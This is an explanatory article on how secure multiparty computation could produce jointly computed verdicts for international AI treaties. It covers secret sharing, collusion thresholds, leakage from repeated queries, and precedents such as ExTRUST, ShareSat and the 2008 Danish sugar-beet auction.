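# Secure multiparty computation for AI treaty verdicts

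## What a jointly computed treaty verdict is

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a set of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function of their secret inputs and learn only the output. Cryptographers worked out the theory in the 1980s, and its first large practical use was a Danish sugar-beet auction in January 2008. A jointly computed treaty verdict would apply MPC to an agreement on artificial intelligence, which no treaty does today. Several states or neutral bodies would each run a computer, and together the computers would determine whether a country had kept a rule, using figures that none of them could read and revealing only the answer.

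The rules mostly concern training, the process that sets a model's weights (the numbers that hold what the model has learned). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. An essay in War on the Rocks describes a similar case in which the two countries declare in advance every training run above a set amount of computing, and an undeclared run above that amount is a breach.

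A state could show that it had kept such a rule by opening its data centres and handing over logs, code and weights. It will not do so, because a rival who copied the weights would have the model, and the logs may describe military work that ran on the same machines. The rival has no reason to accept the state's word, or readings from chips that the state owns and perhaps designed. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe this as a tradeoff between transparency and security, and find it throughout the history of arms control. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification protocol, and one of the main reasons is that effective checks would have gathered trade secrets from civilian biotechnology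 firms.

Harack and colleagues also suggest that a mechanism that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might face no tradeoff between assurance and secrecy. The essay in War on the Rocks is more pessimistic. Each extra measure of assurance may expose something of strategic value, and each effort to limit the exposure leaves doubt that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. MPC is an attempt to build the mechanism Harack and colleagues describe, at least for the part of verification that consists of calculation.

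### Protected chips, commitments and proofs

Three other tools come up constantly in this field, and MPC is easier to understand beside them.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that hides a computation from the machine's owner and signs a report of the code it runs. Companies sell this as confidential computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how parties who distrust each other would use it. They first read the program, then each party shares its data in encrypted form so that only that program, on that particular hardware, can access it. The chip runs the program in the protected area and signs the result to confirm that it came from the approved code.

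The chip signs its report with a secret key stored inside it. An outsider cannot tell a key in a genuine chip from one that somebody made up on a laptop, so the manufacturer certifies the chip's key with its own. Everything a treaty partner learns from the report therefore depends on the manufacturer's key. That may be acceptable for a bank that rents cloud servers, but between rivals it would leave Beijing relying on Nvidia and Washington on Huawei, both of which have built or announced such features. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to move the power to approve a chip's system software from the manufacturer to the state or body that does the checking. The checker would still have to trust the hardware, and researchers have broken protected chips often enough for that to weigh heavily in any comparison with MPC.

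A commitment does less and needs no special chip. The state runs its records through a hash function, a public algorithm that turns data of any length into a short string, and gives the string to its treaty partners. The string does not reveal the records, and nobody can feasibly find different records that produce the same string. If the state opens the records later, its partners hash them again and compare. Harack and colleagues explain that a state can commit to a very large set of files and let the other side choose a small fraction to inspect, so any file might be checked. For a short or guessable secret, such as a single total, the state has to mix in a random value before hashing, because a rival could otherwise hash every plausible total until one matched. A commitment shows only that the records have not changed since the state made it, so a state that committed to false logs would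 still pass the comparison.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the holder of a secret convince others that a statement about it is true without revealing anything else. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, give the example of a barman checking that a customer is old enough. A driving licence also shows him the customer's name, address and height, whereas a cryptographic credential could prove the age alone. Similarly, a state could prove that the number inside its commitment is below the treaty limit without revealing the number. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that people in the blockchain world often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely short and quick to check, which may hide nothing. A treaty drafter would therefore have to ask explicitly for proofs that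 keep the secret hidden.

If one state holds the only secret and the rule is public, a zero-knowledge proof may be all the treaty needs. But in an ordinary proof, the prover must know every secret that enters the statement, and the checking side may have secrets of its own. As Harack (2026) explains in *AI Verification*, a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a state that saw the questions beforehand could train its model to pass them. When two governments each hold part of the input and neither may see the other's part, they need another method to compute the verdict.

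### Splitting a secret

That method usually starts with secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces, called shares, that look random. Suppose the secret is 7 and all the arithmetic is modulo 13, so counting wraps from 12 back to 0. The holder picks two shares at random, say 9 and 3, then chooses a third so that the three add up to the secret. The third must be 8, since 9 + 3 + 8 = 20, which wraps round to 7. Three computers receive one share each.

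If the computers that hold 9 and 3 pool their shares, they still know nothing about the secret. The missing share could be any number from 0 to 12 with equal probability, and each possibility gives a different secret, so no amount of computing power can reveal the secret. Working systems do the same thing with much larger numbers. For example, *CryptDough* (2026), an engine for analysing data that must stay secret, adds shares modulo a power of two and has a second kind of sharing that combines bits with exclusive-or.

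Computers can calculate with the shares of a secret as well as store them. An example in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) uses two parties and the same modulus. One secret, 7, is split into the shares 9 and 11, and another, 5, into the shares 4 and 1. The party with 9 and 4 adds them and gets 0. The party with 11 and 1 gets 12. Those two results are shares of 12, the sum of the secrets, and neither party has seen the 7 or the 5. The parties can therefore add secrets without exchanging messages. To multiply two secret numbers, or to find out whether a secret total exceeds a limit, the computers have to exchange messages, and these messages account for much of MPC's overhead.

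When shares simply add up to the secret, the secret is lost if one computer fails or its owner walks away. Adi Shamir published a remedy in 1979. In a simple example, the secret, 7, is the height of a straight line at position 0, and the line's slope is random, say 4. The three shares are the line's heights modulo 13 at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 2 and 6. Any two points determine the line and so give back the 7. A single point is compatible with every possible secret, since some line runs from it to each height at position 0. *Giskard* (2026), a system for decentralised machine learning on private data, gives the general rule. The holder uses a random polynomial of degree *t* in place of the line, and then any *t* + 1 shares recover the secret while *t* shares reveal nothing. In a treaty, this would prevent a government from destroying the data by withdrawing its computer, but it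 would also allow a group smaller than the full membership to expose them. How small that group may be is a political question as well as a mathematical one.

### The trusted referee

Cryptographers define the security of MPC by comparison with an imaginary referee whom every government trusts completely. Each party privately tells the referee its secret. The referee calculates a function that all of them have agreed on, announces the result to whoever is entitled to it, and forgets the rest. An MPC protocol is secure if taking part in it gives nobody more information, or more power to distort the result, than they would have had with the referee. *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026) states the same aim formally: parties P₁ to Pₙ hold private inputs x₁ to xₙ, and the designated recipients learn only y = f(x₁, …, xₙ), as if a fully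 trusted third party had computed it. The real protocol has no referee. Instead, the parties' computers exchange messages that combine the secrets with random numbers so that the messages reveal nothing beyond the result.

The comparison with a referee also shows what MPC cannot do. The referee announces a result, and the result itself can reveal secrets. If two states ask for the sum of their computing totals, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. This happens even if the protocol works perfectly, because the states chose the wrong function. A yes-or-no verdict tells outsiders much less. Baker and colleagues make the corresponding point about tests inside protected chips, where a "pass" or "fail" result leaves very little room to smuggle anything out. The referee also accepts inputs without checking them. A state that reports half its computing gets a verdict correctly computed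 from a false number, so some other mechanism has to tie the input to what the chips did. Finally, some protocols can stop without a result when a party cheats or leaves, which is awkward in a treaty.

MPC systems commonly separate three roles, which *CryptDough* calls data holders, computing parties and output parties. In a treaty, the main data holder is the declaring state, whose AI activity is under examination. The computing parties are the operators, meaning the states or bodies that run the computers. The output parties receive the verdict, and might include every treaty member or only a secretariat. One government can fill several roles. A rival with a secret test would also be a data holder, and the declaring state might insist on running one of the computers, which would change the calculation of how many operators could collude without compromising security. Much of the literature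 on AI verification uses the terms Prover, for the party that tries to show it has complied, and Verifier, for the party that checks. Under a mutual agreement, each state is both.

In 1982 Andrew Yao posed the original problem of how two millionaires can learn which of them is richer without either revealing his fortune. Checking a cap on training is much the same problem, with a treaty limit in place of one of the fortunes. In 1986 Yao extended the idea to any feasible computation between two parties. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published a general method in 1987 for any number of parties, some of whom may cheat. About a year later Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Wigderson, and independently David Chaum, Claude Crépeau and Ivan Damgård, showed that if the parties have private channels to one another and few enough of them cheat, secrecy need not depend on any assumption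 about hard mathematical problems. *Giskard* still builds on Shamir's shares and on the version by Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson that lets honest parties detect bad shares.

### One term, two techniques

The literature on AI treaties sometimes uses the term "multi-party computation" for something other than MPC. Baker and colleagues, for example, say in a footnote to their explanation of confidential computing that they are describing its "multi-party computation functionality". They mean that several parties send encrypted data to one protected chip, which decrypts the data internally, runs the agreed program and releases the result.

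Computing inside a protected chip (a TEE) serves the same purpose as cryptographic MPC but protects the secrets differently. The chip holds everyone's secrets together in readable form, so their safety depends on the chip's defenses and the vendor's key, and an attacker who opens the chip gets everything. In the cryptographic protocol, no machine ever holds the secrets. They stay safe as long as too few operators are willing to pool their shares, and an attacker who takes over one operator's computer gets only a list of random numbers. The two methods can also be combined, for instance if each operator keeps its shares inside its own TEE. A diplomat who hears that multi-party computation is already running on commercial AI chips should ask which method is meant.

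Some designs would require more than one government to agree before anyone could shut down a chip. This rule controls who may give the order but doesn't hide any data, so it isn't secure multiparty computation, though the two can be confused.

### How far the idea has got

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published design that uses cryptographic MPC to reach an AI treaty verdict, though some proposals come close in different ways.

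Bluemke and colleagues come closest in spirit. They start from what they call the recursive oversight problem, in which an overseer who sees everything could misuse that information and so needs an overseer too. An international inspectorate with access to the training records of two great powers would be an extreme case. They cite MPC as a good example of a remedy, because several chosen parties can jointly govern a flow of information, and cryptographic limits can block unauthorised use that the law could only punish afterwards. However, the applications they discuss are domestic and commercial, with outside researchers examining a company's model, or firms pooling data and wanting a shared say over the product. They give no protocol for a treaty rule, no list of operators and no estimate of cost, and in 2023 they judged that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for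 widespread use.

The proposals that do concern treaties rely on hardware and people. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power draw, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. None is a cryptographic joint computation. When their scheme has to analyse sensitive data away from the chips being checked, one option is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The Verifier supplies and secures the machines, and the Prover controls what leaves the room.

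Harack and colleagues would enlarge that room to a data centre in neutral territory. The declaring state runs its work at home on hardware that produces commitments as it runs. It later brings the underlying data to the neutral site, where both sides have inspected the equipment. The commitments are used to check that the data are the original ones, and agreed code then tests the data against the rules. The site takes the place of a referee and can handle large calculations, which is a strong advantage. Both governments must remain confident that neither has tampered with it. Harack and colleagues think that, with serious effort, the regulation of computing in data centres could become verifiable within a few years.

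Other plans are similar. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, lists three options: data centres log what their chips do, inspectors re-run a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust, and outside measurements such as power draw and bandwidth show what kind of work is under way. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the same institute, sketches a privacy-preserving system, meant for rival states, that engineers could fit to existing data centres. He presents it as a draft and asks specialists to find the mistakes, which suggests how young the field is. Allen and colleagues, who survey the overlap between cryptography and AI, count MPC among the cryptographer's tools, but their examples of tools ready to be repurposed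 to protect AI systems from tampering are zero-knowledge proofs and trusted computing.

The most advanced practical work uses protected chips. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic ran a demonstration in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks this approach could work at scale today for commercial models, but he would not rely on it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it. The demonstration counts as multi-party computation as Baker and colleagues use the term, though cryptographers would call it confidential computing.

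The treaty literature has understandably passed over MPC. The activity that the treaties would regulate occupies thousands of chips for months, and repeating it on secret shares is far beyond what is practical with present protocols. But reaching a verdict can take much less computation than the activity itself. If logs, commitments and sensors have already produced a few thousand trustworthy figures, the only remaining step is to add them up and compare the total with a limit. Existing proposals carry out that step on a chip, on a cluster or in a building that both sides must trust, and a joint computation could do it instead.

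## Turning a treaty rule into a computation

Negotiators often leave treaty language vague and settle its meaning when a dispute arises. A joint computation does not allow this, because the operators cannot see the figures they would need to interpret. The parties have to settle the meaning beforehand, when they write the verdict function. They list the inputs, with the supplier, unit and maximum size of each. They write the test as arithmetic and comparisons, and they specify the output and who receives it.

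### Three rules as functions

A treaty might cap the computing used to train any one model. A developer could train the model at sites in three countries and stay under the limit in each, so the function has to add up the computing from all the sites. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the FLOP used in each country, and let *L* be the public limit. The verdict is 1 (kept) if *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ *L*, and 0 (broken) otherwise. Suppose *L* is 10²⁵ FLOP and the parties count in units of 10²⁰, rounding up, so that *L* becomes 100,000. Entries of 42,310, 35,900 and 18,775 add up to 96,985, so the verdict is 1.

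With this function, a state could still bring an excessive total back under the limit by entering a number just below the modulus. Arithmetic on shares wraps round at the modulus, so a very large entry acts like a negative one. Modulo 13, for instance, adding 12 has the same effect as subtracting 1. The function therefore has to check that each entry lies between 0 and an agreed maximum, and the modulus has to be larger than the sum of all the maxima.

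Most of the drafting work would be defining what *a*, *b* and *c* count. The total might include or leave out failed runs, the computing that generates training data, and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples). Each developer will prefer a definition that leaves out the kinds of computing it relies on. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU*, a classification of proposals for enforcing AI agreements, that a treaty can also set its threshold as a speed, in FLOP per second. The inputs would then describe the number and speed of a site's chips, regardless of how the site used them.

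Rules about hardware need a reliable count of chips, and one way to check a count is to compare chip makers' sales with states' declarations. The maker enters the serial numbers of the chips it delivered to a country. The state enters the serial numbers at its declared sites, plus those it has scrapped or exported. The function counts the delivered chips that appear nowhere in the state's lists and returns 1 if there are at most, say, 200, to allow for breakage and clerical errors. It should also compare the declarations of different states, since otherwise two governments could show inspectors' records of the same chips. Comparing totals would take much less computation, since each side would enter one number per type of chip, but a state could then hide 5,000 new chips by declaring 5,000 that do not exist.

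The Estonian Tax and Customs Board and the company Cybernetica studied the related problem of detecting fraudulent value added tax refunds while keeping the transactions in companies' declarations encrypted (Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, 2014, *Secure multi-party computation system prototype for analyzing risks in value added tax*).

Chip records have more gaps than tax records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimated the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, and attributed 1.12 million to China and the remaining 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. A maker knows a chip's first buyer, but the chip can later be resold or smuggled. A verdict of 0 could therefore mean that chips had moved without the maker's knowledge, and the treaty would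 have to allow for that before a 0 counted as a breach.

The last example is a ban on running models that are not on an approved list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes restricting chips to approved models among 28 mechanisms that could help verify a halt to frontier research. Under the draft agreement Scher works from, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep serving their existing models, so the list would presumably start with those. The function takes the hashes of the weight files that a state's chips loaded during the period and returns 1 only if every hash is on the list.

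This test is easy to write but inconvenient in practice, because changing a single weight produces a different hash. If a company fine-tunes an approved model for a hospital, the new model is unapproved, so the company would have to register every version. To allow small changes, the computation would have to compare the weights themselves, which would increase the input from a few hashes to billions of numbers.

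### Whose secrets are involved

Once the parties have written the function, they can find out whether they need MPC by listing who holds each input and who must not see it.

If the declaring state holds all the secrets, a zero-knowledge proof may be enough. The clearest case is a rule that a state may run only models on an approved list. The list can be public, because a hash reveals nothing useful about a model's weights. The only secret is the state's record of what it ran, so the state can commit to that record and prove that every entry is on the list. A state can prove in the same way that its own training stayed within a cap.

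When the cap covers sites in several states, no single government knows all of *a*, *b* and *c*, so none can write the proof alone, and joint computation is useful. It is also useful for the chip inventory, which compares a manufacturer's customer list with a government's list of sites, and for any check that uses an inspector's secret test.

A small change in the rule can alter the answer. Suppose an intelligence service has obtained the hash of a model that a rival promised to destroy. It wants to find out whether the rival is still running the model without revealing that it has the hash. The check now uses a secret list of forbidden models instead of a public list of approved ones, so two parties hold secrets.

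Checking whether an input is really secret can also avoid unnecessary private computation. Brandon, Stillman and colleagues, in *The Final Security Frontier*, criticise earlier work on joint collision checks between satellites for hiding the satellites' positions, which ground stations can measure precisely anyway. The private arithmetic on those positions took time and protected nothing. The covariance matrices did need protecting, because they show how uncertain a satellite's estimates of its own motion are, and a rival can work out from them how good the satellite's sensors are.

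Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The parties to an AI treaty could therefore treat the locations of these sites as public and use secure computation only for what the chips did.

### What the answer gives away

The parties also have to work out in advance what a curious government could infer from the output.

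Publishing a total is the most obvious way to leak the figures behind it. Either of two parties can subtract its own figure from the total to get the other's, and if there are three states, any two that share their figures can work out the third's. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) gives an example in which only an outside analyst receives the sum.

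A yes-or-no verdict reveals less, but it still reveals something about the other state's figure. Suppose two states have a combined limit of 100 and one of them enters 30. If the verdict is 1, meaning the total is within the limit, that state learns that the other's figure is at most 70. If it had lied and entered 95, it would have learned from the same verdict that the other's figure is at most 5.

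Repeated questions can reveal much more. Suppose a state's secret is a whole number from 0 to 1,023, and a rival may ask whether it is at or below any limit the rival chooses. The rival can halve the range with each question, starting with 511. If the secret is 700, the limits are 511, 767, 639, 703, 671, 687, 695, 699, 701 and 700, and the answers are no, yes, no, yes, no, no, no, no, yes and yes. Ten questions are always enough, because halving 1,024 possibilities ten times leaves one. The rival learns the exact number even if each of the ten protocol runs is perfectly secure.

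Writing the limit into the treaty and barring runs with any other limit is not quite enough to stop a state from searching for the other's figure. In the test *a* + *b* ≤ *L*, raising *a* by 10 has the same effect as lowering *L* by 10, so a state that may change its own entry and run the test again can do the same search without changing the limit. Each state therefore has to commit to its figure before the run, and the operators have to refuse a second run for the same period.

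A query budget limits any remaining leakage. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, so four answers are only guaranteed to narrow a number between 0 and 1,023 to 64 possible values. A rival that gets four verdicts a year on figures that change each quarter would usually learn less than that about any one figure.

The parties can also make the output coarser, for example by releasing pass or fail instead of the number of missing chips, but a failure then comes with no explanation. If three states share a cap and the verdict is fail, a government that kept to its own share learns only that the total was too high. To help with this, the function can privately send a state a list of the delivered chips missing from its declaration, which gives it a chance to find them. Adding random noise to the output, as statisticians often do to protect secrets, suits a treaty badly because the noise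 would decide the verdict when the result is near the limit.

### Comparing secret stockpiles: ExTRUST

The closest existing design to a verdict function between states comes from cyber arms control. Governments collect undisclosed software flaws, and the exploits that use them, for their intelligence services and armed forces. *EXTRUST* (Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues, 2023) starts from the premise that a flaw known to two governments is worth much less to either. Both might then agree to disclose it, so that the vendor can fix it and their own systems become safer. But neither will show the other its collection to find out which flaws they share.

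In their first prototype, each state described a flaw by its type, the affected product and the name of the vulnerable function. It then hashed the description and posted the hash to a shared blockchain, where identical hashes showed a match. These hashes had the same weakness as any commitment to a guessable secret, because a state could test its guesses on its own copy of the blockchain without anybody noticing.

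Reinhold and colleagues recommend a design that replaces the shared ledger with MPC. The states first run a small joint computation to find the length of the longest list, and each state pads its own list to that length with random dummy entries. Each state then sorts its list and attaches two random keys to each entry. The main computation checks the sorting, merges the lists into one sorted list so that identical entries are next to each other, and compares neighbours. For each entry, it releases one key if another state has the same flaw and the other key if no other state does. It shuffles the released keys before publishing them, and each key looks random to everyone except the state that made it. Each state finds its own keys in the published list and learns which of its flaws are shared, but not with whom.

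The output reveals more when only two states take part, because a match then identifies the other holder. The preliminary step also leaks the exact length of the longer list to the state with the shorter one. The parties could avoid this by agreeing on a fixed length beforehand.

Small changes can adapt the same circuit to different rules. Reinhold and colleagues describe one version that reports a flaw only if at least three states hold it, and another that reports it only if certain named states, such as China and the United States, hold it.

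They chose the most demanding security setting, in which every state but one may cheat. To estimate the running time, they built random circuits with as many AND operations as the real one, because an AND operation, like a multiplication, is costly on shares. They ran the circuits on five servers, with a simulated network delay of about 100 milliseconds for a round trip. The estimates, in minutes, were:

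| Entries per state | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 15 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 62 | 146 |
| 500 | 4 | 31 | 134 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 49 | 210 | 492 |

The accompanying text gives the list sizes as 500, 1,000 and 1,500, which does not match these rows, so the figures are best taken as rough. Even the slowest run, at about eight hours, would be acceptable for a weekly check. Running time rises steeply with the number of states, and Reinhold and colleagues do not expect the design to work for many more than ten states unless the states hand the computation to a smaller group of servers.

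For chip inventories, the length of the lists matters more. Two states with 1,000 entries each need 7 minutes. If time grew in proportion to length, two lists of 20.2 million serial numbers would take about 14 weeks, and the time for the merging step grows somewhat faster than proportionally. Specialised protocols for comparing two lists are much quicker, but in their usual form they reveal the matching entries. A chip maker and a government might accept this, since the maker already knows which chips it sold.

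ExTRUST can miss a match when two experts describe the same flaw differently, and better cryptography would not fix this. Reinhold and colleagues accept such misses because false matches would be more likely to drive states away. Chips are easier to match because they have serial numbers.

States can also enter guessed flaws to see whether another state has them, or falsely claim a flaw so that its real owner gives it up. Reinhold and colleagues describe both tricks in discussing the blockchain prototype, and MPC does not obviously prevent either. It does make guessing slower and more visible, because a state can no longer test guesses alone and each joint run accepts a limited number of entries. Reinhold and colleagues had wanted every state to be able to run the check at any time without the others' consent, which the MPC version does not allow. They leave a trial between real governments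 to future work.

### Satellite collisions over secret orbits

Satellite owners also have secret data to compare, and their systems have come somewhat closer to practical use. In *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016) built a protocol that lets two owners calculate the chance that their satellites will collide while each keeps its orbit private. *Efficiency Optimizations on Yao's Garbled Circuits and Their Practical Applications* (2017) sets out the function, which takes each satellite's position, velocity, covariance matrix and radius from its owner and returns a single probability.

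The protocol computes that probability by estimating a double integral to high precision, which is far more complicated than adding up FLOP and comparing the total with a limit. Hemenway and colleagues report that the computation takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. Their security proof covers owners who follow the protocol but try to learn secrets from it, and they show how to strengthen the protocol against owners who cheat. Brandon and colleagues, who also assume that both sides follow the protocol, needed 7.38 seconds for collision avoidance on radiation-tolerant hardware. The two times are not directly comparable because Brandon's calculation is for steering satellites that are already close together.

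ShareSat, a project funded by the European Space Agency, builds on a prototype that Cybernetica published in 2015 (Valdma and Veskus, 2025, *Decade of Advancement*). It splits orbital data among three servers, and its security depends on their owners not colluding. Varkel reports that it releases only the identities of the two objects, the collision probability and the time of closest approach. In October 2025 Cybernetica described the system as validated in a laboratory and was looking for a collision-avoidance service to adopt it (Cybernetica, 2025).

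Varkel's work on ShareSat shows that a secure computation can still give a wrong answer. ShareSat has a satellite's position only at intervals, typically a minute apart, and has to estimate it in between. Drawing a straight line between two known points gave an average error of about 15 kilometres, when the target was one metre. A curve through six points reduced the average error to 3 centimetres but took longer to compute, because multiplication and especially division are slow on shares. Checking a cap on training needs only whole numbers, addition and comparison, so it avoids this kind of error. The error would return if a treaty estimated a site's computing from occasional readings of its power use.

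ShareSat's output reveals more than a treaty verdict needs to. An owner could enter false orbits for its own satellite, see how the collision probability changed, and gradually locate another owner's satellite, much as the rival in the halving example finds a secret number. The parties could limit this with the same query budget.

The satellite comparison makes truthful inputs look easier to get than they are under a treaty. Both satellite owners want the right answer, since either could lose a satellite because of a false orbit, but a government that has trained past the limit gains by entering a smaller number.

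## Choosing who computes and how many may collude

An MPC protocol replaces a trusted referee with a group of operators, so the parties to a treaty have to decide who belongs to the group. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, explains how the organisers of the Danish sugar-beet auction solved a small version of this problem in 2008.

### Three laptops in Denmark

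Several thousand Danish farmers grew sugar beet under contract to Danisco, the only company in the country that processed it. When the EU cut its support for the crop, the farmers urgently needed a way to trade the contracts among themselves. The plan was a nationwide auction in which each farmer would state how much he wanted to buy or sell at every possible price. Such bids show how productive a farm is, and the farmers did not want Danisco to see them while it was renegotiating their contracts. Danisco would not let the farmers run the auction without it, partly because some contracts served as security for debts that farmers owed it. A consultancy could have run the auction as a neutral party, but it would have been very expensive.

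The organisers split the referee's job between three servers. Danisco ran one, the growers' association DKS ran another, and SIMAP, the research project that had built the system, ran the third. The auction drew 1,229 bidders. Each bid covered 4,000 possible prices, and the servers handled about 9 million numbers, which the farmers' computers had split into shares and encrypted.

On 14 January 2008 a representative of each organisation unlocked a laptop with a USB stick and a password. The three laptops, connected by a local network, needed about 12 secure comparisons to find the price at which supply met demand, and about 25,000 tonnes of production rights changed hands. Bogetoft and colleagues did not time the real run, because they thought it wrong to compute anything beyond what they had told the participants. Talviste (2015), in *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation*,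 puts the run at about 30 minutes, most of it spent decrypting the shares.

Any two of the three organisations could have pooled their shares and read every bid. The protocol was also safe only against semi-honest operators, who follow the instructions but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Bogetoft and colleagues accepted this because none of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of an active attack. The organisations mainly wanted to avoid holding the bids, since whoever held them would have been responsible for a leak.

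Rival governments would suspect one another of active attacks, so a treaty has to account for malicious operators, who may send false messages, alter their shares or stop halfway. Designing for malicious operators is safer than designing for covert ones, which cheat only if they are unlikely to be caught, at least where the secrets would be valuable for years. Cankaya argues that a state in an agreement would behave as a covert operator, which may well be right, and protocols designed for covert operators can be more efficient. But they catch a cheat only with some fixed probability, and an undetected cheat may learn another state's secret.

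### What the theorems allow

The collusion threshold is the largest number of operators that can pool what they hold and cheat together without breaking the protocol's guarantee. The proven maximum depends on whether the parties require a verdict every time.

If fewer than a third of the operators collude, the honest ones can always finish and the verdict is always correct. Security is perfect, meaning it holds with no chance of error, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The operators need only a private channel between each pair.

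A guaranteed verdict is still possible if fewer than half collude, but the operators then need a broadcast channel, which delivers the same message to everyone. Without one, a cheating operator could send one number to Brazil's computer and another to Kenya's, and neither could prove to the rest who had lied. The protocol also has a small chance of error, which the designers can make as low as they like.

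Once half or more may collude, no protocol can guarantee a verdict. Protocols can still protect the secrets, and the correctness of any verdict that does appear, against all the operators but one. The price is that a cheat can force an abort, and that security now depends on some mathematical problem being hard to solve. The thresholds for groups of different sizes are:

| Operators | Perfect security, verdict guaranteed | Verdict guaranteed, with broadcast | Abort possible |
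|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Two states that compute alone can therefore choose only from the last column. To guarantee a verdict, they have to bring in at least one outsider.

*On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation*, by Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues, explains the tradeoff between the last two columns. A protocol that relies on an honest majority offers no security once the majority is dishonest. A protocol that tolerates dishonesty by all but one operator protects a state's secret even if everyone else colludes against it, but any single operator can prevent a result. The paper compares this to an election that any voter can disrupt.

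Stored data cannot have both properties at once. Suppose five operators hold shares of a state's quarterly figures. If any two may refuse to help and the other three must still be able to finish, then any three hold enough to rebuild the figures and could do so by colluding. In general, if *s* operators may drop out and *t* operators together must learn nothing, then *s* + *t* must be smaller than the number of operators. Ishai and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for computations that take in data at one stage and use it at a later one. A treaty body would be running such a computation if it collected shares every month and computed a verdict at the end of the year.

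If the states enter their figures and get the verdict in a single session, they can use a protocol that Ishai and colleagues describe. It first runs in the mode that tolerates all but one of the operators colluding. If an operator aborts, the protocol restarts in the mode that relies on an honest majority. A cheating minority can't block the verdict, and semi-honest operators learn nothing however many of them collude. A malicious majority can still get the secrets by deliberately aborting the first mode to force a restart in the second.

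They also give a variant that limits this damage, in which *t* malicious colluders learn at most what they could from running the function *t* + 1 times. Four colluders among five operators would get at most the equivalent of five verdicts. That could matter if the colluders could change their entries between runs, as in the halving search, but would matter much less if commitments kept every entry the same.

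### Five operators and a one-in-ten risk

With a joint verdict, the secrets can leak, the verdict can be false, or there may be no verdict at all. The threshold affects each of these failures differently, as an example with five operators shows.

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of gaining control of each operator, and that success with one makes success with another no more likely. If any three operators can rebuild the secrets, the chance of a leak is the chance that the attacker controls three, four or five of them:

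10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856, or 0.86%.

If rebuilding takes all five operators, the chance that the attacker controls them all is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. But then any one operator can block the verdict, and the chance that the attacker controls at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The table gives the chance that the attacker controls enough operators to break each guarantee.

| Protocol for five operators | Secrets leak | False verdict | No verdict |
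|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerates one malicious operator, perfect security | 8.1% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Tolerates two malicious operators | 0.86% | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| Tolerates two semi-honest operators | 0.86% | 41% | 41% |
| Tolerates four malicious operators, abort possible | 0.001% | 0.001% | 41% |

The first row shows that perfect security is a poor choice in this setting. It removes a negligible chance of mathematical error but lets an attacker succeed with only two operators.

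The protocol in the third row is the kind the Danes used, scaled up to five operators. It protects secrets as well as the one in the second row, but the simplest protocols of this type need a correct contribution from every operator each time they multiply two secret numbers. One cheating operator can therefore spoil the verdict, perhaps without anyone noticing, and for a treaty a false verdict may be worse than a leak.

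Adding operators makes a leak less likely in a threshold protocol. With seven operators and a threshold of three, the chance of a leak falls to 0.27%. But if the protocol needs every operator to cooperate, adding operators makes the verdict easier to block, and with seven the chance that the attacker can block it rises to 52%.

The 10% figure is made up, and no one could estimate the real one with any confidence. The assumption of independence is a bigger problem, because it is certainly wrong for governments.

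### Counting blocs instead of heads

Suppose the five operators are two rivals, A and B, and three neutral states, C, D and E. C and D have defence agreements with A. If any three operators can rebuild the secrets, A only has to persuade C and D to help, and the three of them can read everything B enters. The 0.86% has no bearing on this risk. B would be right to refuse the arrangement, even though its three neutral states make it look balanced.

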